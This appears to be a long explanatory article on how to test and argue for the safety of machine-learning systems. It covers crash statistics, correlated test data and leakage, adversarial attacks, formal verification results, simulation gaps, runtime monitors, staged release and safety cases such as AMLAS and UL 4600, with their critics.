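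Waymo says it approves each new release through a separate process and uses the crash data afterwards to check whether that process works. This is a sensible division. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so a doubling of injury crashes would probably become apparent within a couple of months, but a doubling of deaths could go unnoticed for years.

New roads raise the same problem. The comparison excludes motorways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Analysts make a similar objection, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Even among the current cities, the reduction in injury crashes varied. It was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human crash rate was so much higher in San Francisco.

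An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). Waymo's own, more recent data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two results count different crashes over different periods, so both may be right, but the earlier study's average would have been a poor estimate for Austin.

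### Test cases that count for less

All of these calculations treat each trial or mile as independent evidence. In practice, 1,000 test cases may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

When a test provides less evidence than its number of cases suggests, the most common reason is that many cases come from the same source. In a constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, a model classifies 700 segments of data from 10 people and gets 85.7% of them right. Treating the segments as independent gives an interval of 82.9% to 88.1%. But segments from one person resemble each other, and three people supplied a large share of them. Resampling whole people instead of segments widens the interval to between 67.7% and 91.6%.

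If we take a majority vote over each person's segments to get one answer per person, the model is right for 7 of the 10 people. Its accuracy is then 0.700, with a confidence interval of 0.348 to 0.933, so it might be no better than a coin toss.

Statisticians often estimate the loss with a simple formula. If there are m cases from each source, and the correlation between the results for two cases from the same source is ρ, then n cases are worth about

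n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The sample bound for the aircraft sign detector was 26,393 independent images. If engineers took 12 images from each approach and the correlation within each approach were 0.5, 26,393 images would provide only as much information as about 4,060 independent ones.

Leakage is a different problem, in which information from the test cases gets into training and inflates the score. For example, the same patient may appear in both the training and test sets, or neighbouring frames of one video may be split between them. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compiled reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields.

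Leaked cases should not count toward a safety claim. If half of 30,000 failure-free trials were near-copies of training data, the other half would support a failure probability below 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Developers can prevent much of this leakage by splitting the data by patient, airport or journey before they do anything else with it.

Developers also make a test set less reliable by using it repeatedly. Suppose that 20 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 0.900 and make independent errors on the same 400 test cases. The highest score will be about 0.928 by luck, and the developers will probably choose the version that got it.

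The effect of overusing a test set can be smaller than this suggests. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a photo collection that researchers had used for years to compare models. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed. Recht's team attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to overuse of the old ones.

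Repeated attempts make a zero-failure test less reliable. A team that fixes each failure and reruns the same 30,000 cases will eventually pass, however the system behaves on other cases. Collecting new cases for every attempt is much better but doesn't eliminate the problem. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An assessor who sees a result with no failures should ask how many earlier attempts there were.

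## Methods that test what the metrics miss

Running more tests of the same kind reduces the effect of chance on the results, but it doesn't show how a system behaves in conditions the tests left out. To study those conditions, engineers can disturb the inputs, prove properties of the model mathematically, or simulate dangerous situations. They can also limit the damage from failures they didn't foresee by adding a monitor that takes over or by releasing the system gradually. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification on verifying AI systems, treats proofs and simulation as complements to testing, not replacements.

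### Noise and deliberate attack

The robustness test that takes the least work reuses images the engineers already have. They add blur, noise, rain or dirt to each one and run the model again. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published a widely used set of 15 such disturbances, each at five levels of severity. For the aircraft sign detector, this set would produce 75 recall figures, which could support a claim such as "recall stays above 0.85 in light rain". The engineers can reuse the existing labels, but they have to assume that artificial rain affects the model as real rain would, so they should check a few of the results against real photographs.

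A deliberate attack searches for the worst disturbance within a limit instead of choosing one at random. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the model's error. It changes every pixel slightly in that direction, brings any that have passed the limit back to it, and repeats. The limit is often only 4 of the 255 brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of each of its main image classifiers on the same 1,000 photographs without an attack, after 100 steps of PGD, and under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

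The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not pushed robust accuracy much above 70% on RobustBench, a well-known public benchmark. Even a high score shows only that particular attacks failed. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls it invalid to conclude that a model is robust because an attack failed, since the attack may have missed a failure that exists. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found such missed failures in seven of the nine recent defences they examined. These seven mainly made it harder for attacks to calculate a useful direction for changing the input, and better attacks broke six of them completely and the other partly.

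Attack tests matter more for systems that someone is likely to attack. Nobody gains by hiding from the safety guard on a factory robot, so testing the guard with random disturbances gives a better estimate of how often it will fail. Systems that read road signs are more exposed to attack, since people have fooled vision systems by putting stickers on real objects. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a language model misbehave, is a form of attack testing that uses text.

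### Proving a property of a network

A test checks one input, while formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a region. The property that researchers study most is local robustness. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines it for an input x₀ with the correct label y₀ and a limit ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if it gives the label y₀ to every input x′ that satisfies

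|x′ᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

A single unit is enough to show how a proof works. Suppose that it has inputs a and b and computes max(0, 2a − b), and that its output must exceed 1. At the point (1, 0.5) the output is 1.5. If each input can vary by 0.1, the output is lowest when a is low and b is high, and highest in the opposite case:

lowest: 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2
highest: 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8.

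Every output lies between 1.2 and 1.8, so these two lines prove the property for infinitely many inputs. If each input can vary by 0.2, the lowest output is

2 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.9,

and the property fails. The point (0.8, 0.7) is a counterexample.

Random noise within the 0.2 limit would break the requirement only about once in 64 trials, so 20 random tests would have a 73% chance of finding no failures. An attack would find the counterexample at once, because lowering a and raising b both reduce the output. Of the three methods, only the proof can show that the smaller region contains no failures, although it does not account for how rare a failure is. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) criticises formal methods for this, since they treat all violations equally and can make a network look worse than it is.

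### Why the bounds loosen

Now add a second unit that computes max(0, a + b). When the inputs vary by 0.1, its output lies between 1.3 and 1.7. Suppose that the next layer subtracts the second output from the first. A verifier that remembers only the two ranges gets

lowest: 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5
highest: 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5.

These extremes are impossible because the first unit's output is lowest when a is 0.9, while the second's is highest when a is 1.1. The difference equals a − 2b, which lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so the verifier's range is two-thirds wider than the true range after a single step. If every layer widened the range by the same proportion, it would be about 165 times too wide after ten layers, and the verifier could not prove a property even if it were true.

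Better tools track how each unit depends on the inputs. They also split the problem into cases, one where a unit's output is zero and one where it is positive. With enough splitting the answer becomes exact, but 30 uncertain units can produce more than a billion combinations. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, for deep networks, exact verifiers take too long and approximate ones are too imprecise to prove much.

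### What verifiers can handle now

Developers of these tools compare them in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results, from July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That total is flattering because nearly a third of the problems concerned tiny text classifiers. The winner's results varied widely between types of network:

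| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, a photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

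The VGG-16 result shows that a network's size alone no longer rules out a proof, though some of those 18 problems allow only one pixel to change. The type of network also matters, because transformers are much harder to verify, even with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

The traffic sign result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on accuracy. Two of the three networks were more than 95% accurate on German road signs. Yet in 36 of the 45 problems, the winner found a change of at most 15 brightness levels that altered the answer. (The problems use only nine images, each with five limits, so 36 out of 45 is not a failure rate.)

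Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. One network in the competition was 83.5% accurate on the same set, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it stayed correct on 66.0% of the photographs when every pixel could change by two brightness levels. A similar network trained to withstand changes of eight levels was 57.2% accurate, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it stayed correct on 35.5%.

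Verifiers also make mistakes. In one competition, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the competition's winner. But the problems' designers had removed most of the images on which an attack succeeded, so the competition had almost no way to expose a false proof. On other problems, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect, along with 94 from another tool and one from the winner. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

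### A proof about pixels is not a proof about the world

A proof of local robustness covers small changes to particular images. Fog, a half-hidden pedestrian or a new design of sign usually changes an image far more than the limit allows, so the proof doesn't cover them, or images that nobody chose to verify. The competition included 100 problems about a moving camera, which seem more realistic, and the winner settled 99 of them. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

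The network in use may also differ from the one in the proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that verifiers analyse a network as if its arithmetic were exact, while computers round their results. For instance, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but a computer working in single precision gets 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that work correctly in theory but fail on a computer that rounds or orders its calculations in a particular way, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. The networks were designed to do this, and accidental differences are usually much smaller. Still, a proof for an aircraft's network should cover the version that runs on the aircraft.

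Formal verification is most convincing for small networks whose few inputs have a physical meaning. The collision avoidance networks in the competition have five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. One property covers every situation in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower, which is a real part of the operating domain. Some of these proofs originally took days, but the competition's winner now finishes each within two minutes.

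Most of the remaining effort is people's time. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, reports that training the network, working out a suitable property and proving it took a significant investment. The developers had not evaluated how well the network performed otherwise, and a network that provably stays within a safety limit can still choose doses badly.

### Scenarios and simulation

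Developers design scenario tests around hazards rather than a collection of images. The National Academies describe a catalogue that divides the operating domain into situations, such as turning across a pedestrian crossing or joining a motorway, with different weather and road users. Developers can then set stricter error limits for the situations with the worst outcomes, so that good results on an empty road can't offset bad ones at a crossing.

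A simulator makes rare situations easy to repeat. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every 10,000 km of driving. A car would have to drive 10 million km to meet this situation 1,000 times, whereas engineers can simulate it 1,000 times without endangering anyone. If the simulated car hits the pedestrian twice, the estimated contribution to the risk is

(1 / 10,000) × (2 / 1,000) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per km.

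A good simulator also lets the car's braking change what its camera sees next, which a recorded video can't do. But the estimate is reliable only if the figure for how often pedestrians step out is accurate and the simulated pedestrians, sensors and brakes behave like real ones.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested that last assumption with a small model car on two indoor tracks. They ran hundreds of tests, using the same road layouts and obstacles in four setups: entirely in simulation, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, with virtual obstacles inserted into the real car's sensor data, and with everything real. The car's behaviour varied more in reality than in pure simulation. Differences in what the car sensed affected its behaviour more than differences in how it moved.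 Only the tests with virtual obstacles in real sensor data reproduced the real failures. These tests can't show how large the gaps would be for a full-sized car in traffic, but they are a good reason to keep real sensor data in testing wherever possible.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) is a study of several companies that test automated driving. Engineers who took part said that a simulator can be good enough for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing how it sees, because shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce.

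*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. It can create false confidence by failing to expose a real failure, or false alarms by producing failures that would not happen in reality. These are the misses and false alarms of a confusion matrix, and engineers can count them by repeating simulated scenarios on a test track. Suppose a car fails 20 of 200 scenarios in the simulator. On the track, it fails 12 of those 20 and 9 of the other 180. The simulator has missed 9 of the 21 real failures, so nobody should use it alone to approve a car. Such comparisons are expensive, which may be why research often omits them. Of the 235 studies the paper reviewed, only 61 reported more than one broad type of measurement, such as both what the car sensed and how it drove.

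### Monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor checks a system while it is in use and switches it to simpler, safer behaviour if something looks wrong. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, says many systems are likely to need a layer of fixed rules that stops an AI component from acting outside safe limits.

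For a car, such a rule could use the distance it needs to stop. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, this is

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) ≈ 26 metres.

The monitor would brake whenever a laser scanner detected something solid in the car's path within 26 metres. It wouldn't need to recognise the object, and engineers could verify the rule with the ordinary methods for safety software. They could claim that the car will stop for a stationary obstacle whatever its neural network does. That claim doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out ten metres ahead, and it depends on the scanner working, the brakes performing as expected and the obstacle reflecting laser light, which black surfaces do poorly.

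Many hazards are too complicated for a fixed rule to detect. A monitor that decides whether an image is too foggy or an object is unfamiliar is itself a classifier, with its own misses and false alarms. Suppose fog makes a car's camera unreliable in 1% of the minutes it drives, and a monitor with a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 checks once a minute. In 10,000 minutes, it would catch 95 of the 100 bad minutes and raise 198 false alarms. About two-thirds of its interventions would be unnecessary, and an unnecessary stop on a motorway is also dangerous.

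A monitor for unfamiliar objects is even harder to test. The National Academies suggest keeping some unusual objects out of training and measuring how many the monitor detects. This works only if the unfamiliar objects that appear later resemble the ones the engineers chose, and nobody can check that before the system is in use.

Like a doctor and a classifier reading the same scan, a monitor and a detector may miss the same cases. If each misses 10% of pedestrians, the two together miss 1% only if their errors are independent. In general, the share that both miss is

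0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the result, to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. Two networks trained on similar images will probably both struggle with a dark coat at night. A different type of sensor helps, though heavy rain can affect cameras and laser scanners at the same time.

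Engineers can measure the overlap by testing the monitor on the cases that the detector missed. If the detector misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians and the monitor catches 90 of those, the estimated joint miss rate is 1%. But the monitor's recall is estimated from only 100 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94, and the joint miss rate could be from about 0.6% to 1.7%.

The fallback must also be safe in the situation where it is used. A robot arm can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and carried out its fallback of pulling over, which dragged her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

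### Releasing in stages

Some failures will appear only in use, however good these methods are, and a gradual release limits how many people they affect. Developers often begin with shadow mode, in which the system processes real inputs but nobody acts on its output. A tumour classifier could process 10,000 scans this way while doctors worked as usual, and its developers could later compare its results with the final diagnoses. This measures recall on real patients without endangering them. It can't show whether doctors will look less carefully once they see the classifier's results, so the next stage might be a release to two hospitals, where researchers also study how the doctors respond.

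Before each stage begins, the developers should decide its size and what would make them stop. Suppose a company wants to expect no more than one serious failure per stage, even at the highest failure rate consistent with its record. After 30,000 uses without a failure, that rate is about 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, so the next stage can contain 10,000 uses. If that stage also has no failures, the record grows to 40,000 uses and the following stage can contain about 13,000. At that pace, reaching a million uses would take 13 stages. Few companies would wait so long, and one that expands faster is relying on other evidence, which it should be able to identify.

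Staged release works only if somebody notices the failures. A missed tumour may not show up for months, so a hospital would have to recheck a random sample of the scans the classifier left unmarked. The early sites also have to resemble the later ones. Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different health systems, so success at one would have been a poor guide to the others. IET recommends regular audits and repeating the original tests whenever a model changes. A new version should also go to a small share of users first.

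One objection to a staged release is that the developers are experimenting on the first users. This is hard to defend if they skipped cheaper tests or if a single failure could kill many people. It is easier to defend when each failure is minor, when a person can still step in, or when the existing alternative is clearly worse.

### Matching the methods to the risk

The table below draws on the arguments above. It is not a standard and doesn't replace the methods that a project's standard or regulator requires. The photo album is an example of low risk, the tumour classifier with a doctor who reads every scan is medium risk, and the braking system of a driverless car is high risk. Each risk level includes the methods for all lower levels.

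| Risk | Method to add | Reason for adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Tests with ordinary noise and blur | They reuse existing images and reveal fragile models cheaply |
| Low | A way for users to report errors | Users can see most errors and correct them at little cost |
| Medium | Scenario tests based on the hazard analysis | A good average can hide failures in the situations that cause harm |
| Medium | Attack tests, if somebody could gain by fooling the model | Random noise rarely finds the inputs that an attacker would choose |
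| Medium | Shadow mode, then staged release with stopping rules | Real cases and people's reactions differ from those in the test |
| High | Simulation of rare dangerous events, with a sample repeated physically | The events are too rare or dangerous to wait for, and the simulator may be wrong |
| High | A monitor with a different type of sensor and a tested fallback | The model will sometimes fail, and nobody may be able to step in |
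| High | Formal proofs for the monitor's rules and for small networks | Tests can't cover every input, and these parts are simple enough to prove |

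## Combining the evidence into a safety case

A team that has used several of these methods ends up with results such as a recall figure, a log of simulated crashes and a proof about a monitor. A safety case connects these results to the decision about whether the system is safe enough to use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case in the usual way, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

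Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s and spread after disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. They are now common in rail, defence, and oil and gas, and some AI companies write them for general-purpose models.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

Engineers start a safety case with a claim about a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as its example. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. A design document defines the pump, and a user's guide defines routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The engineers then write a sub-claim for each hazard they have listed (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection). They keep dividing the claims until each is narrow enough for a test result or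 an analysis to support it directly.

The evidence makes the top claim more likely but cannot prove it, so the engineers must also record their doubts. Some doubts contradict a claim, as when an aircraft's sign detector is claimed never to miss a sign but misses one during a trial. Other doubts concern whether the evidence supports the claim. If the test images came from a different camera than the aircraft's, the detector may still work well, but the test is weak evidence that it does. Most doubts about accuracy metrics are of this second kind, because the number is usually correct and the dispute is over what follows from it.

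Hawkins wants developers to look for such doubts every time they divide a claim. For example, a patient might modify the pump, but tests show it is tamper-proof. Patients might ignore the user's guide, so the case has to include training records and audits once the pump is in use. Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials. This was not on the hazard list, so the engineers add a fourth sub-claim.

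Hawkins also recommends separating the argument about hazards from supporting arguments, such as the argument that qualified people compiled the hazard list. When developers mix the two, the case tends to become so long that readers lose track of the hazards.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. It is mainly for models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. Each stage of the method produces evidence and a section of the argument.

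| Stage | What the engineers do | Example for the aircraft sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the component | Miss at most 2 signs in 10,000 |
| Requirements | Translate them into measurable requirements for the model | Recall of at least 0.9 on single images, including in rain |
| Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Images from the intended airports and type of camera |
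| Learning | Train several models, choose one and record the reasons | A network and its threshold |
| Verification | Test the model independently on data its developers have not seen, or prove properties of it | Recall on 26,393 new images |
| Deployment | Install the model, test the whole system and monitor the assumptions | Taxiing trials with the complete system |

If a later stage goes badly, the engineers return to an earlier one. For example, if recall is poor in bright sun, they might collect more images or even reconsider the requirement.

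The requirements have to cover both ordinary performance and robustness, and concern errors that affect safety. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. In a road-sign example from Hawkins and colleagues, the kind of sign, time of day, weather and degree of obstruction alone give 16,856 combinations, so the engineers have to identify the gaps in the data and explain why each is acceptable. Whoever collects the verification data should try to make the model fail, and should hide the data from the developers. A separate data set may provide enough independence for a less critical model, but a more critical one may need a separate team or organisation.

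AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given and records the assumption that they are correct. If the target for missed signs is too loose, the engineers could complete all six stages and still have an unsafe system. The safety case for the whole aircraft system has to justify that assumption.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, covering the whole vehicle. Underwriters Laboratories, which published the first edition in 2020, explains that the standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, it gives criteria for assessing a safety case without dictating its form.

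The criteria mostly concern what the case has to address. UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes the standard, gives examples such as what happens if mud covers a sensor or a pedestrian steps into the road unexpectedly. For each question, the developer describes how the vehicle responds, what timing it assumes, what evidence supports the response and what risk remains. In a case for a whole fleet, the developer answers thousands of these questions. The standard also covers independent assessment and safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the case still holds once the vehicles are on the road.

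The publisher updated the standard for self-driving trucks in 2023. A US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of these trucks to have a safety case showing that the trucks are at least as safe as those without automated driving.

A long list of required topics makes a developer less likely to overlook a hazard such as mud, but it can't stop the developer from giving a weak answer. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies could both conform to it and have very different accident rates. The Robot Report notes that conformance doesn't guarantee safety. Much therefore depends on the assessor's judgment.

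### A small case for the sign detector

The top claim might be that the No Entry alert is acceptably safe at a list of named airports, in daylight and at up to 30 knots. The case takes as given the recall requirement of 0.9 that Pai derived from the hazard analysis.

| Subject | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single images | The network finds at least 90% of signs | Recall on 26,393 independent images |
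| Missed signs | The system fails to confirm at most 2 signs in 10,000 | Tests on complete approaches |
| Timing | The alert leaves the crew enough time to stop | Measured delays, braking tests and pilots' reaction times |
| False alerts | They are rare enough that crews still respond | Hours of taxiing with no sign in view |
| Loss of function | The crew know when the system isn't working | Tests with a dirty, misaligned or disconnected camera |
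| Hazard list | It contains every significant hazard | Review by pilots and airport staff, and past incident reports |

The recall result directly supports only the claim about single images. It also gives some support to the claim about missed signs, if misses in successive images are nearly independent. Both uses depend on the test images being representative of the signs, weather and light at the named airports, and on their being labelled correctly. They also depend on the camera working, the aircraft staying within its operating domain, and the network on the aircraft producing the same outputs as the one tested.

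The other four claims need different evidence, and the one about timing may be the hardest to support. Suppose that the camera takes ten images a second and the first usable one is 85 metres from the sign. If the software needs all twelve images to confirm the sign, the aircraft travels 17 metres while the camera takes them:

1.1 × 15.43 ≈ 17.

That leaves 68 metres, and the aircraft needs 66 to stop if the pilot reacts within three seconds. The network and the warning system then have only about 0.1 seconds to produce the alert, a margin that recall does not measure.

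### Removing one piece of evidence at a time

One way to find out what each piece of evidence contributes is to remove it and see which claims fail.

| Evidence removed | What fails |
|---|---|
| Recall on single images | The claim about single images. The claim about missed signs survives if the approach tests are large enough |
| Tests on complete approaches | The claim about missed signs, since recall doesn't show how the misses cluster |
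| Check that the images represent the airports | The recall result applies only to the conditions that somebody happened to photograph |
| Check of the labels | The true recall could be higher or lower than the measured one |
| Timing measurements | The timing claim, since a correct alert may come too late |
| False-alert tests | The false-alert claim, and probably the timing claim too, since pilots who distrust an alert react more slowly |
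| Camera fault tests | The crew might take silence to mean that there is no sign ahead |
| Review of the hazard list | The top claim, even if all the other sub-claims are true |

The approach tests are much harder to replace than recall, although most developers would present recall first. Reaching 95% confidence in these tests takes about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign.

When evidence is missing, engineers can sometimes narrow the safety case's top claim instead of rejecting the system. If they have no images taken in rain, they can restrict the claim to dry weather, but they then need evidence that crews will not rely on the alert when it rains.

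### Conflicting evidence and shared weaknesses

Suppose that the system confirms every sign in 15,000 approaches at five airports, then misses 3 signs in 2,000 approaches at a sixth. Pooling the results gives

3 / 17,000 ≈ 1.8 in 10,000,

which appears to meet the target. But the rate at the sixth airport is 15 in 10,000. If the true rate there were at the limit of 2 in 10,000, three or more misses would happen less than 1% of the time. The engineers should find out what is different about that airport before they combine the figures. If its signs are faded, they can exclude it from the claim or improve the detector.

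Results that agree can also share a weakness. If the tests of single images and of complete approaches both use film from the same few airports, a flaw in that film could make both results wrong, just as a dark coat can cause both a detector and its monitor to fail. A test at a new airport would therefore add more confidence than another test on the same film.

Assessors would do better to name the weakest sub-claim, and say what result would change their minds about it, than to calculate a single figure for confidence in the whole case. If they judge each of the six sub-claims 95% likely to be true, the probability that all six are true is 0.74 assuming independence, but could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.95 without that assumption. The 95% figures are themselves judgements. More elaborate methods exist, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*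 reports little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually support them with an example that gives a plausible answer rather than with an experiment.

### Who should review the case

The developers know the system best and should challenge their own argument as they write it, but they also want it to succeed. Hawkins therefore adds an independent review, which can happen several times during development. Reviewers from another team in the company might be independent enough for the sign alert, because losing it counts as a minor failure, but a driverless car's braking system needs an outside assessor.

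Reviewers also need the right knowledge. For the sign detector, they should include someone who can judge the test data, someone who understands the aircraft's warning system, and a pilot who taxis at busy airports. Reviewers need to see the failed tests and earlier attempts as well as the finished document.

### The case against safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always produce an argument and evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is. People who set out to show that a system is safe will concentrate on the evidence that supports this, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson proposes that certification should not be based on an argument for safety at all.

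The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Contractors prepared it in 2004 and 2005, and in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry into the accident, said in a speech that the contractors produced a large amount of paperwork to show that the aircraft was safe but missed obvious risks. The safety case's faults included prior assumptions that the aircraft was safe and a lack of input from the people who operated it.

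As Hawkins points out, the inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. Leveson therefore goes too far in saying that the inquiry placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. The inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk. The accident shows that a bad safety case can be dangerous, because people may trust it and stop looking for hazards.

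A tidy argument can also be mistaken for a proof. Before anyone mentioned allergies, the insulin pump had three listed hazards, each with its own sub-claim. If good evidence had supported every sub-claim, the diagram would have looked complete, and nothing in it would have shown that a hazard was missing.

Leveson would rather have analysts search for ways a system could be unsafe. In one of her examples, independent analysts studied how a new US missile defence system might launch a missile by accident. They found so many ways that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of them, every component was working as intended.

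This kind of search is compatible with a safety case, since engineers can enter each scenario as a challenge they have to answer. Hawkins's method makes such challenges routine, which should reduce confirmation bias but probably won't eliminate it, because developers may prefer challenges they already know how to answer. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that avoiding the bias completely is extremely difficult or even impossible. Some of the challenges should therefore come from people who gain nothing if the system is approved.

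Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil and gas for ten years, gives most weight to the regulator in his review of Leveson's paper *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a real problem. For that reason, Britain and Australia rely on regulators to challenge each offshore safety case rigorously. This is a good reply where such regulators exist, but few regulators yet have much experience with learned models.

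### Do safety cases improve safety?

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases are worth the effort. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the evidence for their value as poor, a notable admission because the three are researchers at York, where much of the method originated. They also found little serious research on whether the effort would be better spent on other safety work. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and practitioners' accounts of their own experience, gathered in interviews.

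Leveson has written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that Leveson's paper gives no source for this claim and that published North Sea data don't support it. Major accidents are so rare, and have so many causes, that accident rates may never show whether safety cases reduce them. Wilkinson also quotes a 2003 review of the British rules, which found good support for the view that the rules improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. But the review covered perceived benefits, and people who have put years into a safety case may overrate its value.

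Habli and colleagues argue that safety cases should be compared with the alternatives, such as detailed standards that tell engineers what to do. The evidence that stricter standards reduce failures is also thin, and many of the methods they prescribe don't work for learned models. A safety case is therefore a reasonable choice for these models, mainly because it forces developers to state assumptions that an accuracy figure leaves out. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work by helping engineers understand their system better. If so, a company that hires consultants to write the case, or generates it automatically, would lose much of the benefit.

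### When to reopen the case

A safety case describes one version of a system in one use. When the developers retrain the sign detector, they have to repeat the tests of recall, missed signs and false alerts, because the new network may fail on different signs. AMLAS requires them to repeat the deployment stage for every update. They also need to run new tests if they change the camera or processor, even if the network stays the same. Evidence about the airport signs themselves may still be valid.

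A new use can change the hazards as well as the evidence. Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model, and the same principle applies to this system. If the airline lets the system brake the aircraft by itself, a false alert could cause an unexpected stop and injure a standing passenger, so the engineers would have to revisit the hazard analysis. Adding an airport is a smaller change, but they would still have to check its signs and lighting.

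An incident should reopen the safety case even if nobody was hurt. Suppose the system misses a sign and the pilot stops in time. The investigators should identify which sub-claim was wrong and why the evidence for it was misleading. If a parked vehicle half hid the sign, the engineers need to know how often that happens and whether any test images included a sign hidden in this way.

Field data can contradict an assumption before an incident occurs. The timing claim assumes that pilots react within three seconds. If records show that they often take four, the aircraft needs about 82 metres to stop from full speed but has only 68 left after the twelve images, so the claim fails even though recall hasn't changed.

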